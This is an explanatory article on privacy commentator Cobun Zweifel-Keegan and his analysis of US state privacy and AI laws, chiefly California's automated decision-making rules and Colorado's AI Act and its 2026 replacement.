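# Cobun Zweifel-Keegan on US state privacy and AI legislation

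## Who is Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, and what kind of commentary does he write?

Cobun Zweifel-Keegan is an American privacy lawyer and the Washington, DC, managing director of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a not-for-profit association for people who manage personal data and AI systems in organisations. Since 2022 he has written a newsletter column, now called "A view from DC", along with longer legal analyses. He covers how American lawmakers and regulators treat personal data and, increasingly since 2023, AI. Many of his readers have to comply with the laws he writes about, so he spends more time on what a bill covers and whom it binds than on whether it should pass.

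### The laws in question

The United States has no general federal law on how companies may use personal data. Congress has legislated by sector, with separate laws for areas such as health records, credit reports and children's data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal privacy regulator, covers much of the rest, largely through consent orders (also called consent decrees), which are settlements in which a company accepts binding terms from the agency. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog call these settlements a "common law" of privacy, as Polonetsky, Tene and Selinger note in *Consumer Privacy and the Future of Society*, the introduction to a 2018 handbook.

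States have filled the gap with comprehensive privacy laws, which give consumers rights over personal data across most industries. California passed the first, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in 2018, and 19 states had such laws by 2025, according to Andrews in *Why targeted AI action could be the path for US regulation*. A company operating nationally must follow all of these differing laws, which people in the field call a patchwork. Congress could replace the patchwork through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bipartisan 2022 bill, would have preempted most state privacy laws, but the full House never voted on it.

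AI bills have followed a similar course. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by state lawmakers in 2025, nearly 150 of which became law. Congress enacted no general AI statute that year. Party control makes less difference than one might expect. Tech Policy Press's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that about 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted AI legislation, against 69% of those under full Democratic control. The parallel with privacy is loose, though. State attorneys general at the conference Andrews covered said that narrow bills, on matters such as children's online safety, would probably do better than cross-sector ones. Some in Washington want a moratorium, a fixed-term federal ban on enforcing state AI laws.

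The privacy statutes and the AI bills share a vocabulary, though not always the same definitions:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Profiling | Automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person |
| Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) | Software that processes personal data to make, or help people make, decisions about individuals; each law draws the boundary differently |
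| Consequential decision | A decision with a serious effect on someone's life, such as one about a job, a loan, housing or health care |
| Developer and deployer | The developer makes an AI system; the deployer uses it to make or inform decisions about people |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Unlawful unequal treatment or effect that results from using an automated system; its legal test differs between bills |

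Much of Zweifel-Keegan's writing is about statutory wording that can affect whether a legal claim succeeds. Suppose a bank (the "deployer") buys a credit-scoring model from a software firm (the "developer"). Each loan refusal is a "consequential decision", and if the model turns down one ethnic group far more often than others, someone may allege "algorithmic discrimination". Whether that allegation succeeds can depend on a few words in the statute, such as those that determine whether an unequal effect is enough or the claimant must also show intent.

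### Career

Zweifel-Keegan studied psychology at Colorado College and then law at the University of Colorado, where he graduated in 2016. The biography on the IAPP's page *Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, CIPP/US, CIPM* lists internships during law school at the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC, a Colorado technology association and AT&T. He became interested in privacy because his first name, which comes from a creek in West Virginia, made him easy to track online.

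He first worked at the IAPP in 2016 and 2017 as a fellow of its research programme, now part of a centre named after the privacy scholar Alan Westin. He studied how uniform data-privacy norms spread around the world as privacy work became a profession. Under the name Cobun Keegan, he and J. Trevor Hughes, the IAPP's president, wrote a chapter on this topic for the *Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy*, "Enter the Professionals: Organizational Privacy in a Digital Age". The handbook's editors, Polonetsky and colleagues, cite the chapter for their statement that within a decade privacy had become a "full-fledged profession", with a body of knowledge, certifications and formal legal status.

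The topic helps explain what he wrote later. Legislatures set rules one jurisdiction at a time, but a privacy officer with standard training can apply the same practices everywhere the employer does business. On that view, a profession can spread norms that no single statute imposes. He returned to the theme in *Building the next generation of security and privacy professionals*, a white paper he wrote with Anokhy Desai.

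In 2017 he moved to the Better Business Bureau, and he became deputy director of privacy initiatives at BBB National Programs, which runs industry self-regulation programs. He advised the parts of the organization that handled two frameworks for moving personal data between countries, the EU-US Privacy Shield and the Cross-Border Privacy Rules. Both were voluntary but enforceable. Under Privacy Shield, a US company that publicly certified it would handle Europeans' data to an agreed standard was legally bound to do so.

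The EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020. Soon afterwards, Zweifel-Keegan defended the model in an interview with Duball, in *Volunteer Spotlight*. He called himself an advocate of "certain kinds of self-regulation and co-regulation" and said that self-regulation "can be robust when it includes independent oversight". He pointed out that participating companies had to meet requirements for their privacy policies and were named on a public list, and that consumers could take complaints to an independent body. He had watched businesses improve their practices as standards rose, so long as they did not face too much uncertainty.

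This is as plain a statement of his own preferences as he has made, but he had a stake in the matter, since his employer ran one of the complaint services. Waldman's *Industry Unbound*, which is warier of corporate privacy work, observes that the information industry "seems to be getting on the privacy bandwagon" and that technology companies have hired thousands of privacy professionals. A large privacy staff is weak evidence of good practice when the company pays the people who check it. Zweifel-Keegan's condition of independent oversight partly addresses that worry, provided the overseer is independent of the industry that funds it.

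### The IAPP and its neutrality

The IAPP appointed Zweifel-Keegan to his present post in February 2022 (IAPP, 2022). His job is to deal with industry, civil society, Congress, federal agencies and the White House, and keep members informed about what happens there.

The IAPP was founded in 2000. Hughes told Business NH Magazine in *After 25 Years, IAPP Leader Sees Demand Skyrocketing* that it had about 300 members when he took charge. It now describes itself as the largest association in its field. It offers training, conferences, research and professional certificates, two of which, the CIPP/US and CIPM, Zweifel-Keegan holds. Hintze Law's *Susan Hintze Appointed to the 2025 IAPP Board of Directors* lists privacy or data-protection officers from Google, Volkswagen and GE Healthcare among the directors who joined the board in 2025.

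The association calls itself "policy neutral", and an editor's note on its published analysis repeats the phrase.

The IAPP uses the label to describe the institution, which serves members who disagree and does not campaign for or against bills. Individual authors can still hold opinions, and Zweifel-Keegan does. A writer who is neutral between bills also still has to choose which questions to ask about them. Zweifel-Keegan usually starts with those of a compliance officer, who wants to know whether a law applies to the company, what paperwork it requires and by what date. A tenant rejected by a screening algorithm would first ask whether anyone has to explain the refusal and whether a lawsuit is possible. The IAPP also benefits when rules multiply, whichever party wrote them, because more rules mean more demand for trained people.

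It therefore helps to separate what Zweifel-Keegan reports, what he infers and what he favours. In "Could the Senate act on AI before privacy?", a June 2023 column in his *A View from DC*, he cited a report by the news site Axios that the Republican senator Josh Hawley was circulating five principles for AI legislation, including a right for individuals to sue over harm from AI models. He inferred that few other Republicans would support that right, but did not say whether people should have it.

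### The column

The column began in March 2022 as "Heard around DC", a bulleted roundup of the week's news with some jokes at the top. The 8 April edition, the IAPP's *Heard around DC* (2022), opened with an item about a red fox that had bitten pedestrians near the Capitol, then covered the State Department's new cyberspace bureau. The title "A view from DC" first appeared that May and had replaced the old one by late summer. An essay on one subject took the top of the page, and the news items moved below it.

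The column still follows that layout, with the essay followed by a list headed "Here's what else I'm thinking about", upcoming events, and a request for feedback that includes a joke. On 1 April 2022, for example, the IAPP's *Heard around DC* (2022) invited readers to send in "general foolishness". The column goes out in the IAPP's *United States Privacy Digest*. He writes separate analyses of subjects that need more space, including California's draft rules on automated decisions.

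Zweifel-Keegan asked a lawyer's questions even in his early roundups. During the fight over the sale of Twitter, he asked in *Heard around DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2022) whether law serves as a floor or a ceiling for company policy. A few months later, in a mid-2022 edition of *A view from DC*, he asked what people mean by a "strong" privacy law. It might have demanding substantive rules, a broad scope, serious enforcement, or a good fit with other frameworks. A law can be strong in one of these ways but not another, so a strict law with wide exemptions may protect fewer people than a mild one without them. He therefore usually reads a bill's definitions, scope and exemptions before turning to its politics. He doesn't always do this; the June 2023 column, for example, is mostly about which Senate committee would control which issue.

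### The turn to AI in 2023

By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had made AI a pressing matter in Congress, and Zweifel-Keegan approached it with ideas he already had about privacy. In late April, under the headline "We need zero trust for privacy and AI", he argued in the IAPP's *A view from DC* that policymakers were wrong to treat consumer trust as a goal, when it "is a by-product". "Zero trust" comes from computer security, and he used it to mean demanding proof at every opportunity. He made a comparison with cars, for which government sets minimum standards for safety and quality, and manufacturers compete for trust above that minimum by pointing to independent tests and ratings. For data and AI, he likewise wanted a legal baseline, then outside indicators that consumers could check, with trained professionals to keep practice up to date.

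Car ratings work because engineers broadly agree on how to measure a crash. AI had no such agreement, and Zweifel-Keegan himself quoted the evidence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had written in its AI Risk Management Framework that there was no consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods for risk and trustworthiness" in AI. Without agreed measurements, an independent assessor has little to assess against. Zweifel-Keegan treated this as work still to be done, which is reasonable, but in 2023 his proposal was further from practice than the car analogy suggests.

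Zweifel-Keegan thought the country already had a good deal of its legal baseline for AI in place. In an October 2023 column for *A view from DC*, "Sectoral rules make US AI governance policy leader", he praised the American habit of regulating sector by sector. He argued that laws requiring fair or safe outcomes apply to decisions made with AI just as they apply to decisions made by people. His example was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination. Without needing a new statute, the agency had told employers how to assess whether hiring software has an adverse impact under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and how to use such software without breaking disability law.

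The EEOC's chair, Charlotte Burrows, had said that civil-rights lawyers and software engineers often live in "two different worlds". Zweifel-Keegan wrote that translating between them was "precisely where AI governance professionals come in", applying his earlier argument about professions to a new one. The argument also suited his employer, which was introducing the head of its new AI Governance Center that month. He also recommended three sets of voluntary standards for AI in hiring, one of them from BBB National Programs, where he had helped to develop programmes on AI in employment.

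The case for existing law is sound up to a point, since a discriminatory hiring decision is still unlawful when software makes it. But the column relied heavily on agency guidance and White House policy, which a new administration can drop without an act of Congress. Zweifel-Keegan was then expecting an executive order on AI from President Biden. Biden issued it in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

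That order prompted the column that best shows his method, "The fight over defining 'AI' is far from over", published in the IAPP's *A view from DC* in November 2023. The order borrowed its definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute, and he analyzed its grammar. In the first sentence, AI means a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for a set of human-defined objectives, and the "or" means that any one of the three is enough. In the second sentence, AI systems use inputs to perceive "real and virtual environments", abstract those perceptions into models, and use the models to formulate options. Because this list is joined by "and", a system must do everything on it. He then asked whether the definition would cover a system that perceives only one kind of environment, or one that makes predictions from objectives set by a machine. Read literally,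 the text might exclude both, though he acknowledged that people generally understood the definition to be broad.

He read the provisions on high-risk systems in the same way. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" by a five-part test, all of which a model had to meet, and used modifiers such as "broad", "easily" and "serious", any of which could start a legal dispute. A draft memo from the White House budget office instead listed purposes, such as detecting emotion or deception in people, for which a federal system would be presumed "rights-impacting" unless the agency's chief AI officer documented a reason to decide otherwise. The list is easier to apply than the order's definition, but it lets an official at the agency that wants to use the system decide whether to exempt it.

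His last example was a new bipartisan bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. It would have classed AI systems as "high-impact" if they were "specifically developed with the intended purpose" of making certain decisions about housing, employment, credit and similar matters. Zweifel-Keegan did not dwell on that wording, but it could matter a great deal, because a general-purpose chatbot that an employer uses to sort job applications was not specifically developed for that. He was more interested in the bill's reference to rights and safety, which was close to the wording of the budget office's memo, and he tentatively suggested that ideas about AI risk might be starting to converge. The bill also referred to decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect" on a person's access to housing, employment, credit and the like. State legislatures had already used nearly the same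 phrase in the profiling provisions of their privacy laws.

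## How do state privacy laws already regulate AI, in his analysis?

Privacy law regulates AI through those profiling provisions. A system that scores loan applicants or ranks job candidates uses personal data, so a privacy statute can govern it without using the word "AI". The statute, or regulations issued under it, may require the company to tell people about the scoring beforehand (notice), explain it when they ask (access), let them refuse it (opt-out), and assess its risks in writing before it starts (risk assessment). How much AI the law covers depends on how it defines profiling or ADMT, and Zweifel-Keegan gave most of his attention to that definition when California drafted its rules.

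### California's 2023 draft

In late 2023 the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the CCPA, released an early draft of rules on ADMT. In an analysis for the IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan traced the draft rules to one sentence in the California Privacy Rights Act, the law that amended the CCPA. That sentence directs the agency to issue regulations on access and opt-out rights for businesses' use of ADMT, "including profiling". The act mentions ADMT nowhere else and does not define it, so the agency had to decide what the term meant and when the rights applied.

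The agency defined ADMT broadly, to include any software that used computation to make or execute a decision "or facilitate human decision making", so the rules could cover a system even if a person always had the final say. Zweifel-Keegan compared this with Colorado's privacy regulations and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Colorado's regulations also cover "human involved automated processing", but they allow some exceptions to the opt-out for such systems, whereas California's draft applied the same exceptions however much a human took part. The GDPR prohibits "fully" automated decisions that lack a legal basis. He inferred that some American states would cover more systems than the EU while imposing lighter requirements on each one, and that privacy officers would struggle to make opt-outs work across so many settings.

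Meeting the definition was not enough to trigger the duties. The draft listed six uses that would:

- decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on loans, housing, insurance, jobs or health care;
- profiling of employees, contractors, job applicants or students;
- profiling of people in publicly accessible places;
- profiling for behavioural advertising;
- profiling of children under 16;
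- processing personal data to train ADMT.

The agency had marked the last three for its board to discuss, and Zweifel-Keegan suggested the marks "could preview future disagreements". He thought the item on training could matter well beyond California, because it would have given people notice and a way to refuse before a company trained certain AI systems on their data.

A business that used ADMT in one of these ways would have to give a "pre-use" notice describing its purpose and linking to an opt-out. Someone who asked for more could learn the system's logic, its intended output, how the business would use that output, and whether anyone had evaluated the system for validity, reliability and fairness. Opting out before processing began would keep the person's data out of the system. If processing had already begun, the business would have to stop as soon as feasible, within a limit that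 Zweifel-Keegan gave as 15 days. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) allowed 15 business days, or about three weeks.

He also described the exceptions more broadly than the draft did. He wrote that the rules "would not apply" to systems a business needed, and used only, for security, fraud prevention, safety or delivering a service the consumer had requested. The draft removed only the duty to offer an opt-out. The business still had to provide notice and access, though it could withhold details that would undermine its security, anti-fraud or safety work. To rely on the service exception, it also had to document that it had no reasonable alternative. A compliance officer who relied on the article alone might have omitted notices that the draft required.

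### From "facilitate" to "substantially replace"

By the time formal rulemaking began in November 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency had narrowed the definition slightly. Its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that "substantially" facilitated a human decision. Businesses still thought this was far too broad. Some commenters warned that it could cover spreadsheets, calculators and databases, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Privacy World (2025) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency on 23 April 2025 to reconsider the draft.

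The agency published a much reduced version in May. According to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025), the agency projected that the changes would save California businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64% of the earlier draft's cost, and would cut the cost of the ADMT provisions by 83%. The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the ADMT rules as "cut to the bone".

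Local News Matters reported that unions, digital rights groups and privacy groups opposed the cuts. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told LAist that the rules had got "weaker and weaker" with each version, and linked this to pressure from the technology industry. The board still adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, and California's Office of Administrative Law approved them that September.

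Under the final text, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a tool that works on personal data counts as ADMT only if its computations "replace" human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. Substantial replacement means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a human to count as involved, that person must:

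1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse it together with any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision.

The California Privacy Protection Agency gave its reasons for narrowing the definition in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). It wanted to concentrate on higher-risk uses, make the rules simpler to implement "at this time", and bring them closer to other jurisdictions. It also reserved the right to widen the definition later. The final scope is close to the European one that Zweifel-Keegan had contrasted with the draft, but California mostly requires notice and choice, whereas the GDPR starts from a prohibition.

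The agency also shortened the list of triggers. Notice, opt-out and access requirements now apply only when a business uses ADMT for a "significant decision", California's term for a consequential decision. The agency removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from that category and excluded advertising. The ADMT duties no longer cover any of the three items that Zweifel-Keegan had flagged as likely disputes, nor do they cover profiling at work and in public places, which he had presented as more settled. Some of these activities still require a risk assessment. For example, a business must do one before it uses personal data to train ADMT for significant decisions or infers an employee's performance from systematic observation.

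The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but a business already using ADMT for significant decisions has until 1 January 2027 to comply with the notice, opt-out and access rules, so as of December 2026 nobody has seen how those rules work in practice. A business must complete a risk assessment before it begins new processing, and has until the end of 2027 to assess processing that started before the regulations took effect. The first filings with the agency are due on 1 April 2028.

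### An applicant, a ranking and a recruiter

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications. Its software ranks them, and a recruiter makes the final choice. The 2023 draft would have covered the software on two grounds, because it facilitated an employment decision and because it profiled job applicants. The employer might have claimed the exception for delivering a requested service, which the draft illustrated with a résumé-screening firm that must sort thousands of résumés within hours for a same-day job. That claim looks weak for 400 applications on a normal hiring schedule. The draft also presumed that an alternative existed if the industry used one, and recruiters have long read résumés themselves.

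Under the final rules the answer depends on what the recruiter does.

| | 2023 draft | Final rules: recruiter weighs every applicant | Final rules: recruiter follows the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the software ADMT? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notice before use | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opt-out | Yes, unless an exception applies | No | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Explanation on request | Yes | No | Yes |
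| Notice of rights after a rejection | Yes | No | No |
| Risk assessment | Yes | Not for the ranking alone | Yes |

Many recruiters fall between the last two columns. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 400 applications has exercised judgment over those 20. Nobody has looked at the other 380, so on a literal reading the software alone rejected those applicants, and the employer owes them notice and an explanation if they ask.

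Even then, they may have no way to opt out. The final rules don't require an employer to offer an opt-out if it uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer can also avoid offering an opt-out by letting applicants appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

The law firm Littler advises employers to weigh the burden of meaningful human involvement against the cost of complying with the ADMT rules. That is sensible advice, and it shows that employers have an incentive to use human involvement to avoid the rules. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* expressed concern that companies would claim human control when a person was merely "signing off on hundreds of automated decisions a day". The three-part test prohibits counting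 that as human involvement, but this is harder to enforce, because an employer that decides its recruiter passes the test sends no notice, and a rejected applicant may never learn of a ranking to challenge.

The California legislature tried to go further with SB 7, a bill on workplace software. It covered tools that "assist or replace" human judgment, which would have included the recruiter's ranking in every version of the example. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Tomezsko, Gage and colleagues (2025) report in *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws* that he saw the new privacy regulations as the right way to address many of the bill's concerns and wanted the state to see how well they worked first. Those regulations were narrower than an earlier draft, which he had pressed the agency to reconsider.

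### Connecticut and the patchwork

Zweifel-Keegan found a different approach in Connecticut, whose legislature voted in 2025 to rewrite much of the state's comprehensive privacy law. His IAPP column on the bill, "Double toil and trouble in Connecticut's privacy amendment", walks through the changes, starting with scope. The existing law applied to businesses that processed the data of 100,000 consumers, just under 3% of the state's population, and the amendment cut the threshold to 35,000, or less than 1%. A business that sells any Connecticut consumer's data, or processes any sensitive data, is covered whatever its size. Scope matters for AI because consumers have no rights under the law over profiling by a lender or landlord it doesn't cover. But the amendment also exempted some companies in finance, insurance and health, where automated decisions matter a good deal.

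Two of the changes directly concern AI. First, a company's privacy notice must state whether it collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. California's 2023 draft would have gone much further by letting people refuse. Second, people can review and question automated decisions based on profiling, a right he likened to language in Minnesota's privacy law. For housing decisions, they can also ask for a correction and a new analysis.

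With an opt-out, people have to object to a system before it has done anything to them, and most will not bother. A right to question applies after the decision, when someone has lost a flat and has a reason to ask why, but it is less help to a person who never wanted the machine involved. Zweifel-Keegan did not rank the two approaches. He compared State Senator James Maroney to a mad scientist, crediting him with watching other states and mixing their ideas into something new.

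He wrote that column before the governor had acted. By November 2025, in another IAPP column, "Is the US privacy patchwork here to stay?", he was counting "Connecticut's overhaul", which takes effect on 1 July 2026, among the year's completed amendments. After five years of rapid growth, the year had brought no new comprehensive privacy laws, but nine states had amended their existing ones. He found it hard to tell whether these changes made the patchwork more or less divergent. Connecticut had largely borrowed from other states, which makes it easier for a company to run one programme for all of them. But small differences can still be costly. Maryland's definition of biometric data covers data that "can be used" to authenticate someone's identity, while other states cover only data that a company uses or intends to use that way. A company holding ordinary photographs might therefore come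 under Maryland's definition but not the others.

He expected new regulations, including California's, to change companies' daily work more than any of the amended statutes. That seems right, since a business must build notices and opt-out procedures for the ADMT rules, but can often adapt an existing process when a statute's list of sensitive data changes. California's final rules also partly support his point about interoperability, because they let a business reuse a risk assessment it prepared under another state's law if it adds whatever is missing.

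He concluded that the patchwork, "in some form, is here to stay". Even if Congress passed a privacy law, he argued, states would go on making rules for particular sectors and for children. The qualifier "in some form" perhaps makes the prediction too safe. It would still be correct if a federal law overrode every comprehensive state statute and left a few rules on children's apps, which would be an enormous change for his readers.

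### Should privacy law single out automated decisions?

Some critics want Congress to end the patchwork of state laws, and think AI rules don't belong in privacy law. In April 2025, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics told a House working group that privacy legislation should keep "a fundamentally tech-neutral approach" (Stout, 2025, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*). He argued that existing privacy rules can provide a remedy when an AI system misuses personal data, as they would for any other technology. He wanted Congress to address AI separately, sector by sector, and preempt state laws on automated decision-making technology. He criticized California's 2024 draft for defining AI so broadly that it covered almost any system whose outputs could influence its surroundings, and argued that such rules would burden small firms for using ordinary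 software.

The criticism was not aimed at Zweifel-Keegan, and his October 2023 column shows that he holds a similar view on regulating by sector. The California Privacy Protection Agency answered it in a way the following month, when it deleted the definition of AI and explained that its rules protect personal information whether or not they name the technology that processes it. One commenter worried that companies would now escape the rules by calling their algorithms "AI", and the agency replied that ADMT includes any technology that replaces human decision-making. The rules can therefore cover an old scoring formula in a spreadsheet, but they do not cover a chatbot that drafts emails.

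That answers the objection as it applies to technology, but the rules still treat machines and people differently. A bank that uses software to reject borrowers by formula owes them a notice, while a bank that has a clerk apply the same formula by hand does not. Stout would presumably ask what extra harm the computer does. One answer is that a flawed formula in software can turn away thousands of people before anyone notices, but that argument is about fairness as much as privacy.

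The narrower rules did not satisfy Stout, who said after their final approval that the "core framework remains rigid". PYMNTS's *California Gives Final Approval to New Regs* (2025) presented this as a disagreement with Zweifel-Keegan, who had said that the rules "add clarity to some important questions", such as how California's privacy law applies to employees. The remarks are compatible because Zweifel-Keegan was telling privacy teams what to work on, while Stout was judging the policy. Project DISCO, a technology industry site, was happier with the outcome and interpreted the agency's retreat as recognition that "AI law is not a subfield of consumer privacy law". Colorado's legislature had acted on a similar premise in 2024 by passing an AI Act separate from its privacy statute.

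## What does he make of state laws written specifically for AI?

The Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, was the first broad state law on AI systems that make decisions about people. A system was "high-risk" if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado enacts first-in-the-nation comprehensive AI guardrails* (2024). Developers and deployers of such systems had to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, disclose certain information, and report discrimination to the state attorney general. Deployers also had to assess each system's impact, run a risk management plan, and let people appeal adverse decisions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Colorado becomes first U.S. state to enact broadly applicable AI law*. The duty of care mattered most in principle, because a bank that never checked its credit model for bias could break the act even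 if no borrower had yet proved discrimination.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". JD Supra's *Colorado's First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* reports that his letter to legislators highlighted the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. He also warned of a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. He wanted the legislature to tighten the definitions, narrow the scope and simplify the governance requirements before the act took effect in February 2026.

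### The proposed rewrite, SB 318

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's original sponsor, and Representative Brianna Titone introduced a rewrite on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended. Zweifel-Keegan reviewed it in an IAPP column, "Colorado considers re-forging AI guardrails".

The 2024 act had its own legal test for algorithmic discrimination. SB 318 would have redefined the term as using an algorithm in a way that violated existing anti-discrimination law. It would also have removed the duty of care and the mandatory reports to the attorney general. With all three changes, the bank's loan refusals would have been unlawful under the AI Act only if they already violated civil-rights law.

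Several changes in SB 318 favoured developers. A developer that published its system's weights, the numbers needed to run it, could have escaped the act by meeting basic disclosure requirements. Zweifel-Keegan called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill would also have stopped treating companies that "intentionally and substantially" modify a system as developers, so a firm that retrained another company's hiring tool would have had no duties as a developer. Smaller businesses and companies covered by the federal credit-reporting statute would have had exemptions too.

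The bill would have given deployers a large exemption by applying their duties only when an AI system was the "principal basis" for a consequential decision. It defined "principal basis" much as Colorado's privacy rules describe a decision without "meaningful human involvement". But where the duties did apply, deployers would have had to disclose more, offer a stronger right of appeal and interpret new terms such as "competitive" and "time-limited" decisions. The bill would have moved the act's start to 1 January 2027 but required deployers' disclosures to consumers from 1 May 2026.

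Zweifel-Keegan concluded that SB 318 would leave deployers "carrying more weight" than under the existing act. He is right that they would have had more to do on appeals and disclosures, and that they would have held a larger share of the remaining duties. It is harder to accept that their total burden would have grown, because the bill would also have freed them from the duty of care, incident reports, and any duties over decisions in which a person played a meaningful part.

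He saw the bill as part of a wider trend. Over the past year, he wrote, AI policy had "pivoted from prioritizing risk management to privileging innovation", and he noted that California's privacy agency had announced deep cuts to its ADMT rules the same week. The claim fits Colorado and California well, but Texas is more complicated. In the IAPP's review of the 2025 session, Zweifel-Keegan and Richard Sentinella, a research fellow at the association, explain that the new Texas AI law offers a safe harbour from prosecution to companies that find their own violations through internal review, if their risk management programmes substantially follow a recognised framework. The state attorney general can also demand records of a system's inputs, outputs and safeguards. A careful company in Texas therefore has reason to do much of what Colorado had planned to require.

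Zweifel-Keegan quoted others on whether the rewrite was good. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, had told the *Colorado Sun* that industry got "nearly all of the changes it wanted" and public interest groups got only a fraction of theirs. Scherer still thought the law's foundation was strong, and added that "this might be the best we can get right now".

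### From delay to repeal

The session ended before legislators voted on SB 318. Polis called a special session that August, and the argument moved to who should pay when an AI system discriminates. In a later column for the IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan described the last public compromise, which would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, generally meaning that a person who wins a lawsuit can collect the whole sum from either company. The compromise failed, and legislators agreed only to delay the act until 30 June 2026. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) attributes the failure to industry pressure, especially over developers' responsibility for their systems' effects.

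In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department said the act compelled developers to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics and also allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity. On 27 April the court granted a joint request from xAI and Colorado to suspend enforcement, as Gibson (2026) records in *xAI v. Weiser*.

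Colorado then replaced the act before it took effect. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies to automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 318 (2025, failed) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to avoid discrimination | Yes | No | No |
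| Reports to the attorney general | Yes | No | No |
| Test for discrimination | The act's own | Existing law | Existing law |
| AI's role in the decision | Substantial factor | Principal basis, for deployers | Material influence |
| Are substantial modifiers developers? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appeal to a human | Yes | Yes, restructured | Yes, where commercially reasonable |
| Start date | February 2026, then June 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

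The legislature thus enacted the deletions that Zweifel-Keegan had described a year earlier. It also cut impact assessments and risk management programmes, according to Crowell & Moring's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. But several other changes he described did not survive, including the "principal basis" test and the tiers for smaller firms. Davis Wright Tremaine lists no open-weights exemption among the exclusions for developers, though it lists one for developers who do not know that someone has built their product into a covered system.

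SB 26-189 also handles liability differently from the failed compromise. In discrimination cases under state law, each company is liable in proportion to its fault, and a developer is generally not liable if the deployer used the system outside its intended purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes a similar split in Polis's own draft. The law voids contract terms that try to shift this liability to the other party. Deployers still deal with the public and do most of the work, as Zweifel-Keegan had said of SB 318, but they have much less to do than under the 2024 act.

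### The ranked applicants in Colorado

For the employer whose software ranks 400 applicants before a recruiter chooses, the ranking would very probably have been a substantial factor under the 2024 act, so the employer would have needed an impact assessment, a risk plan and an appeal process. Under SB 318, the employer would have had no duties as a deployer if the recruiter weighed every applicant. If the recruiter followed the ranking, the employer would have had to provide disclosures and appeals once a phase-in for employment decisions ended.

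SB 26-189 covers the employer in both cases if the ranking affects who gets the job. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists ranking and scoring among the ways a system can materially influence a decision. The employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool, which it can do with a link on the application page. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must explain the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then correct a wrong employment date, but not the score, and can ask for reconsideration by a person with authority to override the result. The employer has to grant reconsideration only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that matters a great deal when several hundred people are rejected for one job.

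In a column for the IAPP on 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan compared Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, with California's rules. California's rules cover only software that substantially replaces human judgment, while Colorado's law covers output used to "make, guide or assist" a decision. He told readers to "note the verbs", because the Colorado law can cover a tool that doesn't decide anything on its own. He said that California goes farther on rights, since a business there must generally offer either an opt-out or a human appeal. The difference on appeals is fairly small, because Colorado gives people a right to human review. It is larger on opt-outs, because SB 26-189 has none. Colorado's privacy law lets people opt out of some profiling, but it does not protect job applicants.

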